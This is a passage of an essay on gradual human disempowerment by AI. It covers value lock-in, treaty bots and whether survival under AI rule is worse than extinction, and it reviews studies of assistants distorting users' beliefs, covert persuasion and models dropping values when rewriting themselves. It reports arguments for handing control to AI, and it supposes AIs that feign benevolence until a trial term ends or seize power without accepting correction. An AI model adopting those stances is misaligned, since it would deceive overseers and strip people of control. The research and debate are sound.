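Nobody has observed a society losing control in this way. The largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

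They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the trees, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

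It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

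Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. At these rates, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

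Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. No conversation showed clear signs of a distorted value judgement. The true rates are probably higher, because people may never tell Claude that they regret taking its advice.

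The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), also describes it as apparently increasing. The cause is unclear, since different kinds of people may have started giving feedback. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is worrying because companies use people's immediate preferences to train AI systems. The higher ratings could also mean that some people like being told what to do.

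The rates are approximate, partly because a Claude model did the rating. In a test, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are one level apart. The initial filter also missed just over a tenth of the moderate and severe cases.

We can learn little about collective control from these findings. A resident of the comfortable town could have accurate beliefs, live by their own values and have no influence over the power stations. Someone who lets Claude write all their love letters can still vote, strike and own property. The difference is clearest in the software conversations, where a programmer who hands over a month of coding isn't disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about exactly this sort of delegation.

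Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams defer to AI on questions of value, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting what people care about, even if all of it is still credited to people.

### Delegation at work

Evidence from workplaces is more directly relevant to the argument, but more limited. In April 2026 a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes, workers in the AI projects the group examined spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent change in the skills the work required.

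This fits the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which people hand over tasks and become supervisors. It doesn't show that the supervisors had lost control or that their skills had declined. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect both, but their position paper draws on other people's studies, many about older kinds of automation. The argument about taxes and representation depends mostly on governments, and there is even less evidence about how much they have delegated.

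### Would rights, advisers and laws be enough?

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that they exaggerate how much people's influence depends on being useful. People keep their property and votes when they stop working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them. If AI made an economy much richer, voters could tax a small part of its output and everyone could live well.

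But pensioners live among working people, who expect to be pensioners one day and whom the state still needs. People can also keep their property after losing power. The British House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911, and many of its members' families stayed rich for generations. Rights could therefore keep people comfortable without keeping them in control, but only as long as the state chose to enforce those rights.

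Some economists would argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, since it frees her for legal work. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the principle but doubts it would help much. People are slow and unreliable by the standards of an automated factory, and involving them has a cost. If a worker adds $5 an hour of value but checking his work costs the company $6 an hour, the company won't employ him even for free.

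Duvenaud argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that humanity could lose control even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. Aligned AI could defend people's interests. For example, everyone might have an adviser that read every new bill, explained its effects and warned them when a company was gaining too much influence. But an adviser might also correctly tell a factory owner that automation was weakening people's influence and that she would go bankrupt if she refused to automate. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the argument, treats alignment as only the first of two problems. The second is keeping people in control of a world in which AI outperforms them at almost everything.

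Advisers might help with that problem too, if millions of them negotiated an agreement that their owners would never have managed to reach and checked that everyone kept to it. This seems the most promising reply to Kulveit and colleagues, since a general agreement would remove the obstacle of competition. But it requires people to want advisers that protect their independence, and the users in Sharma and colleagues' study tended to prefer the conversations that threatened it.

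Finally, people could notice what was happening and pass laws against it, as they eventually did with tobacco. Scientists had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and although the industry resisted for decades, many countries now ban cigarette advertising and smoking indoors. A slow loss of influence would also give voters many elections in which to react. But voters kept their influence throughout the fight over tobacco, whereas AI could weaken it by taking over their jobs.

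A gradual loss also has no single defining event, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out, so there may never be a disaster that prompts governments to act. And a law could fail without anyone breaking it. The EU's AI Act calls for effective human oversight, but if Mitchell and colleagues are right, a company could employ overseers who are too tired or inexperienced to catch much. Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits on AI could sacrifice some of its benefits, that companies might get around them, and that they might work less well without international coordination.

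CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported in October 2026 that researchers think the time to prepare is now, and that one of them calls the danger "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at the top of his list. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Chooi thinks many people feel powerless because a solution would take great effort from all of society. That feeling could prolong a loss of control, since people who think reform is hopeless won't attempt it.

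*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI could replace electricians, soldiers and judges, those people would keep their leverage, and others could rely on them. AI has continued to improve quickly since both scenarios appeared in 2025, so it would be unwise to count on an interruption. But the argument that people could lose control this way depends on AI taking over nearly all the work that gives them influence, and it is weaker if people keep doing some of that work.

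Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, far above the medians of 5–10% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. By doom he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, so his figure isn't an estimate of how likely people are to survive but lose control.

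## Could values become fixed without force?

People could keep their votes, wages and armies and still never change course if everyone with power had stopped wanting anything different. The residents of the comfortable town might win back the power stations and run them just as the AI systems had. No surveillance or punishment would be needed, because neither the residents nor their children could take any other way of living seriously.

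Whether fixed values are a form of disempowerment depends on how they became fixed. People who debated a question and agreed on the answer have not lost control over their future. But people have lost much of that control if AI systems shaped their views for them, or if they live under an agreement that their great-grandparents made and nobody can amend.

### Why values have kept changing

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which might cool and set. He sees the same pattern in history, and A Happier World, whose videos adapt the book, uses the example of China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of philosophical experiment that produced Confucianism. The Qin emperor, who unified China in 221 BC, tried to suppress rival schools by force, and his dynasty fell within about 15 years. Later dynasties gave government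 jobs to men who knew the Confucian classics, and examined candidates on them until 1905. Ambitious families taught their sons Confucian values to help them get these jobs.

MacAskill, quoted in Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, thinks a culture can also spread without conquest by attracting immigrants, having more children or coping better in a new environment. If the whole world came to share one set of values, those values would face much less pressure to change. MacAskill still thinks conquest may be the most likely route. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticises his starting point, including the claims that society is unusually easy to shape now and that flexible periods tend to give way to rigid ones. The Chinese example supports both sides, since Confucian government lasted a very long time but ended after a series of defeats by foreign powers.

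In a later essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains why the next such period might not end. Values have kept changing partly because people die and can't decide what the next generation will care about. He expects most new minds to be AI systems, whose preferences developers can choose, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as newcomers replace older scientists who die. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designed its newcomers to agree with it would lose one of the main sources of that progress.

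People might also edit their own minds. A believer could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and if he also made himself want to stay that way, he would never undo the change. Social pressure could spread the practice well beyond fanatics, because people might want to prove that they could never adopt a view their neighbours found repugnant.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how much possible futures differ in value, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is a personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events that would cause the fall will happen.

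### Hearing one's own opinions back

Chatbots learn from what people write, and people learn from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lock in a whole population's beliefs, including false ones, because people would count the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she is fairly sure that immigration lowers wages. Developers train the next version partly on conversations like hers, and it tells her the same thing. She takes this as a second opinion and grows surer, although the chatbot's answer is partly based on her own opinion.

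In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes a new but imprecise observation, and the AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to all of them. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

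(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies old confidence by the left-hand side. With 100 users and weights of 0.2, that factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. New observations add only a fixed amount each round, so they soon stop mattering. With weights of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so old confidence fades and the group finds the truth.

Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. The model also assumes that nobody ever realises the AI is echoing them. In reality, people check facts, and AI can learn from sources other than human opinion.

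They then ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline would be good for future generations. On all four, the simulated people converged on a view near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in principle, but a small language model told to trust an authority may defer much more readily than a person would.

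The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, the change after these switches was downward on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two.

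Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the drops. The ideas in people's messages to a chatbot could also become less varied even if their beliefs don't. For example, someone might stop writing about religion because they now use the chatbot mainly for work.

Personal assistants could slow change in another way, by holding people to their own past. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled this at Google DeepMind. In their model, changing circumstances keep favouring new values. A person's values move towards these at a rate *w*, while the assistant pulls them back at a rate α towards its picture of what the person used to value. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ. If circumstances change steadily, the person's values are out of date by

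(1/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

steps of the model. With their standard settings (*w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the lag is 20 steps without an assistant and 40 with one. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce it to 24.

The assistant's picture of the person is always only 10 steps out of date, however strongly it pulls on the person's values. The two therefore seem to agree, and the person has little reason to stop trusting the assistant while both fall behind changes in the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and a flattering assistant would make it harder to escape. But they assume that assistants pull on people's values and don't show how strongly. They also measure success by how well values fit the circumstances, not by whether the values are right, so people who adapted quickly to a cruel regime would do well in the model.

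### How easily does AI change people's minds?

A few companies' models answer most of the questions people ask chatbots, so a bias those models shared could push much of the world in one direction. AI is already very good at open persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Its advantage came mainly from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

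People may also resist persuasion by AI less than persuasion by other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to a person. People tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

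Hidden persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. Chatbots can't force people into open debates, so Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

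*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's political opinions when told to argue for a side, but that without such instructions, the models' own leanings had no measurable effect. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli found no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside experiments.

This is good evidence against fast, hidden manipulation by an everyday chatbot. Slow influence on values depends on whether small shifts add up, which an eight-week experiment can't show. If covert argument moved opinion by another point every eight weeks and none of it faded, the total would be about 6.5 points a year. But persuasion does fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If, for illustration, 40% of the accumulated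 shift survived each eight-week period, the total would never exceed

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points.

The researchers also tried to change a view that people already held. A child who learned what is fair from the same assistant as all her classmates would have no earlier view to defend. In the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, people mostly hear what they already think, which they probably resist less than arguments against their views.

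Persuasive AI might even fix people's values in place by making people harder to persuade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people who know AI can argue convincingly for anything might become more stubborn and distrust all arguments, including good ones.

### AI that keeps its makers' values

An assistant that learns from its user at least changes when the user does. Developers could instead build AI that kept the values they gave it, then let it teach and advise people for generations. In Tomašev and colleagues' equations, this means setting λ to zero and leaving the other settings unchanged. If circumstances then changed once and permanently, people's values would move only a third of the way from the AI's values to the ones they would otherwise have reached, and would stay there for as long as the AI kept its influence.

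Such an AI would also face cases that its makers hadn't foreseen, like the copied minds that might or might not count as a town's residents. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI itself creates many of these cases by changing the world. For example, before millions of people used AI to write, nobody had to decide whether honesty required them to say that a machine had written their letter.

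AI doesn't keep its values automatically, either. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and in 22 of 54 runs at least one core value disappeared from one version to the next. The count relied on keywords, so some values may have survived in different wording. Even so, makers who wanted their values to last would probably need safeguards like the resets and stored copies described in *AGI and Lock-in*.

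### Agreements that nobody can amend

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "treaty bots" for AI systems that enforce a treaty, like those in *AGI and Lock-in*, and points out that they could keep the treaty in force indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it. Suppose two powers have treaty bots enforce a ban on one kind of biological research. A century later, both governments want to lift the ban because the research could cure a common disease, but the bots still enforce the treaty as written. The original governments signed without being forced to, and their successors would face force only if they tried to leave.

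This would be a clearer case of disempowerment than a slow drift in opinion, because people would want to change something important and have no way to do it. A single country could put itself in the same position by building AI soldiers and police that obeyed only its current constitution.

People might make such agreements with good motives. A treaty might prevent a war, and MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that leaving values open can seem morally reckless, since a later generation might turn to fascism. Fascists would have the same reason to fix their own values first. Even short commitments could become permanent if people used each period of security to prepare a longer one, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

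### Would competition prevent it?

Hanson thinks MacAskill confuses two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over and impose its values on everyone, or many groups might compete until the fittest values become the most common. Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he expects them to converge much faster if a central power regulates the competition.

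MacAskill favours some regulation of that kind, such as international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Ideally, he would like a "long reflection", in which people would debate what a good society is, perhaps for many centuries, before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that any body powerful enough to arrange this could end up fixing values itself. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

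His warning about central powers is convincing, and it applies to treaty bots too. But competition wouldn't necessarily leave people in control. It favours whatever values help a group win, so values could keep changing for ever without anyone choosing the direction. Competition might also end, as Karnofsky suggested, if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack.

### When is lock-in harmful?

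Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abandon its basic principles of human dignity and democracy. The original US Constitution protected the slave trade in the same way, by forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states from federal interference, but too few states ratified it.

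Lock-in does the most harm when it makes a mistake permanent and stops people from discovering or correcting it. A lasting ban on moral philosophy would hide mistakes, whereas a lasting right to free speech helps people find them, including any in the way the right itself works. When humans enforce the rules, people can still change them, as Germans could by replacing their whole constitution, but this might not be possible if AI enforced them.

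The risk of making a mistake permanent also grows with the number of values people fix. Suppose a society has ten moral convictions, each with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Fixing all ten would carry about a 40% risk of making at least one mistake permanent, compared with 5% for fixing only one. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill similarly argued against aiming for a particular utopia because today's best guesses contain errors nobody can see yet.

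But leaving every rule open to change is dangerous too. If a bare majority could repeal the rule against one person commanding the whole army, whoever took command might then prevent any further repeals. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, meaning that people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

### Fixing only the procedures

One response to the paradox is to fix only the procedures for changing things, such as elections and free debate, and leave everything else open. But procedures contain values too. If the world had permanently fixed its voting rules in 1900, almost no women would ever have been able to vote in national elections. A similar problem could arise if AI systems turned out to matter morally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that giving every copy of an AI a vote would give most political power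 to whichever systems copied themselves fastest, but permanently excluding AIs from voting could be a serious injustice.

The rules about who votes would therefore have to remain open to change, even though a majority could then take away other people's votes. A narrower rule might work better, such as a ban on decisions that people couldn't later reverse. Under this rule, a country could let AI judges hear appeals for ten years, but couldn't let them choose their own successors forever. Whoever decided which changes were reversible would still have considerable power.

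Open procedures also do little good if nobody would ever use them to change anything. If parents designed their children to share all their views, elections could continue indefinitely without changing any policy. A society that wanted to keep its options open would have to protect differences of opinion as well as votes, perhaps by limiting how far anyone could design the next generation's values and by ensuring that people had several independent AI advisers.

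Agreements could also expire unless each generation renewed them. A treaty bot might shut down after 30 years unless both countries voted to keep it. But if each renewal carried a 2% risk of war, the chance of at least one war over ten renewals, or three centuries, would be about 18%. A permanent treaty would avoid that risk, but people would have to live with any mistake in it.

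## How bad is survival without control, compared with extinction?

The last step in Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI is a moral judgement. If AI permanently disempowered humanity without people intending it, he thinks there is a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, the same class of disaster as extinction. He says he hasn't thought about this step very much.

The argument for it combines Ord's definition of existential catastrophe with Bostrom's view that most of what is at stake lies in the long-term future:

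1. An event that destroys nearly all the value humanity's future could have had is an existential catastrophe.
2. With people in control, that future could be vast and very good.
3. People who have permanently lost control can't bring that future about themselves.
4. Whoever holds power instead will achieve only a small part of its value.
5. So permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, as extinction is.

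The argument depends most on its fourth premise, because people could lose control while the future kept its value. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the claim that people would lose power from the claim that this would be bad.

The second premise has critics too. Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny that adding happy people makes the world better, and that others fear our descendants might suffer. Anyone who agrees with either group has less reason to regret losing the far future, whether through extinction or disempowerment.

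The argument also assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to resources. Suppose an AI leaves people the Earth and keeps a billion times as much for itself. If those resources would have let people create a billion times the value, they have lost almost all the value they could have had. But if life on Earth is worth 10 and each tenfold increase in resources adds only 1, a future with all the resources would be worth 19, and people would keep more than half of that value.

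What people have lost is hard to define, and Carlsmith leaves the question unresolved. He counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. As with lock-in, whether an event qualifies depends on who could still change course. If a path stays open whenever a dictator could choose it, even a permanent dictatorship closes off very little. Another option is to count any large drop in the future's expected value, but then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought would be a catastrophe.

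### Five futures, three moral views

How much people would lose depends on what matters. One view is that we should add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, including AI systems if their lives can go well or badly. Another is that self-government matters in itself. A third is that people alive today should take priority.

| Future | Total welfare | Self-government | People now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
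| Extinction, with no AI left behind | Everything lost | Nobody left to govern | Everyone dies |
| Comfortable people with no say | Nearly everything lost, if the AI makes little of value | Lost, except in local matters | Little lost, and perhaps a gain |
| People kept in misery | Possibly worse than extinction | Lost, even in private life | Possibly worse than death |
| Human dictator | Depends on what he does with the resources | Lost for everyone outside his circle | Depends on how he treats them |
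| AI civilisation whose members have good lives | Perhaps little lost, or a gain | Lost for people, though the AI systems may govern themselves | Depends on whether the AI spares them |

These views disagree most about the comfortable town. If an AI cured its diseases and ended its poverty, the people alive today might be much better off than they are now. Even on the total view, billions of good lives are far better than none, but they are only a tiny part of what was possible. Someone who holds that view would therefore work almost as hard to prevent this outcome as to prevent extinction.

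Who loses control also matters. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. If an AI overthrew a dictator who already ruled everyone, most people would have no self-government left to lose, and they would mainly care how the AI treated them.

### Would an AI civilisation be a loss?

Some people would welcome AI successors. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article from May 2026, describes a symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that the symposium's organiser, Dan Faggella, thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something similar but now disagrees.

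In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want transformed humans, such as uploaded minds, to take over from our species. Torres regards both views as pro-extinction. If transformed humans took over, however, at least some people would still be in control.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes a more cautious case from utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. Satisfying an AI's preferences could matter as much as satisfying a person's, even if the AI wanted something odd. A person's wish for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's wish to make a paperclip, and either might enjoy having their wish fulfilled. AI systems might well be conscious, since consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common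 ancestor was a flatworm. They would also learn many of their ideas about value from human writing.

People might not use the future well either. Few are utilitarians, and most would spend new wealth on themselves and their families. Many want to leave nature alone, even where it contains great suffering or where data centres in its place could support vast numbers of happy AI minds. The essay concludes that aligning AI might make little difference to total welfare, or even reduce it.

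Christiano, quoted in the essay, compares AI systems to companies people create rather than children they raise. He thinks an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe is as realistic as AI systems making their own kind of art. According to the essay, though, even such an AI might be conscious and enjoy its profits.

But deliberate effort could matter more than such side effects. Suppose resources spent on creating good lives produce 1,000 times as much welfare as resources spent on anything else. A civilisation that devoted 1% of its resources to good lives would then produce about eleven times as much welfare as one that devoted nothing. The comparison therefore depends on whether people or misaligned AI systems are more likely to make that effort. At least some people want to make it, but nobody knows what goals the AI systems would have.

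Carlsmith doesn't expect greater intelligence alone to make AIs want it. He takes more seriously the idea that intelligent agents might learn to cooperate, but thinks people would be unwise to rely on this when they had little to offer or withhold.

Human control could also harm AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep those systems safe while treating them well. On the total view, a human future that depended on mistreating billions of conscious AI workers could be worse than one in which those workers were free. This weakens the case for keeping human control whatever the consequences, but a misaligned AI might not treat other AI systems any better.

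### Could people live well under a benevolent AI?

Others want people to survive and flourish with AI in charge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes "handoverism" as the idea that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI, gently and by choice. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that he expected a benevolent AI to rule over permanently disempowered people. He thought this much better than everyone dying, though it wasn't the outcome he preferred.

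Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo is a critic, and what the estimate means depends on whether it counts people who, like the employee, only expect handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports handover, but Williams doubts his denial.

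Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recounts the writer Scott Alexander's argument that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people would only need to ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. This is hard to dispute if results are all that matter and the AI really is benevolent. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions like this leave little room for people to determine their own future.

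An example with invented numbers separates the two issues. Suppose a benevolent AI would achieve 90% of the future's possible value, an AI that only seemed benevolent would achieve none, and people in control would achieve 50%. Handing over power would be worthwhile if the AI had more than about a 56% chance of being benevolent. For someone who thinks self-government is worth another 20 percentage points in itself, the chance would have to be above about 78%. People who disagree about handing over power may therefore disagree about AI, about the value of self-government, or about how well humanity would do by itself.

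A trial period would help with the first of these. In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a reader suggested making an AI the guardian of a world government for a fixed term, after which people could keep it, replace it or end the arrangement. This wouldn't be permanent disempowerment if the guardian left when people told it to. However, an AI that only seemed benevolent might behave perfectly until its term ended.

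Carlsmith doesn't think people have a deep right to power over AI. He says sharing power with it may turn out to be right, but people should choose to do so deliberately and with full understanding. This is why his premise covers only unintended disempowerment. But a deliberate handover could still be a mistake, and if it were irreversible, later generations would have to live under it without having chosen it.

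### Outcomes worse than extinction

Someone might keep people alive to hurt them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says an AI, or someone paying it, might threaten people to influence another party that cared about them. He thinks the result would probably be worse than death if the AI carried out the threat. An AI that developed distorted preferences about people during its training might also create a future that was bad on balance, though probably much less bad than one designed to maximise suffering. He considers such motives unlikely but possible.

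Suffering could also arise without malice. Pain helps animals avoid damage, so an AI might give its own workers something like it if that made them more useful. If it didn't care how they felt, it might create vast numbers of them. This could happen even if the AI killed every human, but not if an asteroid wiped out humanity before anyone built such an AI. So on the total view, extinction by asteroid could be better or worse than extinction by AI.

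Even a small chance of such a future could affect the comparison. Suppose extinction with nothing left behind is worth 0, comfortable survival is worth 1, and misery on a huge scale is worth −200. If survival without control has a 1% chance of leading to that misery, its expected value is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01,

which is worse than extinction. If the misery were worth only −50, the answer would be 0.49, and survival would be better. Nobody knows the right numbers. One participant in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought that almost nothing short of endless torture could be as bad for humanity as extinction, while another would rather AI killed everyone than let certain people rule.

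### A human ruler or an AI ruler?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively argues that a human dictator might be worse than a misaligned AI, though most people would probably prefer the human. He argues that evolution often rewarded human selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. He thought the models available when he wrote were, as a result, kinder and more honest than most people.

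But a typical person or AI would not seize the world, so Davidson compares the people who would with the AI systems that would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's moral quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 but have less predictable values, with a standard deviation of 3. If scores follow a bell curve and only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. In this example, AI systems are better than people on average, but the ones that seize power are worse than the people who do.

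Davidson doubts this reasoning, because an AI with fairly good goals might still seize power if its developers had failed to make it cooperative and willing to accept correction. In the extreme case, where seizing power was unrelated to how good an AI's goals were, the AIs that took over would still average 1. He expects the truth to be somewhere between that extreme and the reasoning he doubts.

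A human ruler also has some dangerous traits that an AI might lack. Someone who seizes the world is likely to be self-obsessed and may be vengeful or sadistic. People also make more mistakes than an AI would, so a human ruler might mishandle threats or dangerous new technology, although one who followed AI advice could do as well as an AI. But some tyrants are cruel mainly because they fear rivals or want more wealth, and they might become kinder once they had nothing left to gain.

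The weakest part of the case is the assumption that future AI will resemble today's friendly assistants. Davidson acknowledges that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which reward whatever gets the work done. This training might produce a system that cares about tidy code and finishing on time, and that fills the universe with something of no value to anyone. He suggests training AI programmers in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, where developers would sometimes check how the AIs treated them.

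Several readers of the online version thought a human ruler would still be better on average. One argued that an AI was much more likely to cause extinction, because AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, while almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. This reader added that most of what people want, such as love and obedience, involves other people. Another replied that past tyrants needed human helpers, and that Hitler, given absolute power, might have replaced almost everyone with AI systems whose company he preferred.

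The first reader answered that life under a dictator could improve one day, whereas extinction rules this out for good. This is a strong reason to choose a dictator over extinction if he might fall, but a much weaker one if AI makes his rule permanent. It also doesn't favour him over an AI that leaves people alive and might itself lose power. The comparison between the dictator and such an AI depends partly on which regime people would have a better chance of ending.

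### What the answer changes

Greenblatt thinks people with typical views should act much the same whether an AI takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, and whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. Any survivors would still have lost control, and the future would probably be much less good. Preventing the takeover would avoid both the deaths and the loss of control.

He is probably right about people who care mainly about the long-term future. For those who give priority to people now alive, the split matters more, especially when deciding whether to slow AI down. About 60 million people die each year. On the generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. If a takeover would kill 25% of the world's eight billion people, the delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of takeover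 by more than 3 percentage points. If a takeover would kill 90%, a cut of about 0.8 points would be enough. If it would kill nobody, no cut would justify the delay by this measure, though someone who valued self-government could still support the delay.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly finds a clear case for a long delay only on the view that the human species must survive, a view it rejects. It still favours work on alignment for the sake of people now alive, since AI that shares human preferences would probably keep them alive and make them richer.

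The comparison between human and AI rulers also affects priorities. Alignment makes an AI less likely to seize power for itself, but an AI that reliably obeys its owner could help that owner seize power. If a human dictator might be as bad as a misaligned AI, developers need to make sure an AI follows orders and also limit what anyone can order it to do. If some takeovers can't be prevented, it is worth trying to give AI values that would make its rule less terrible, even though those values might never be needed.

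## What has to be in place before control is lost?

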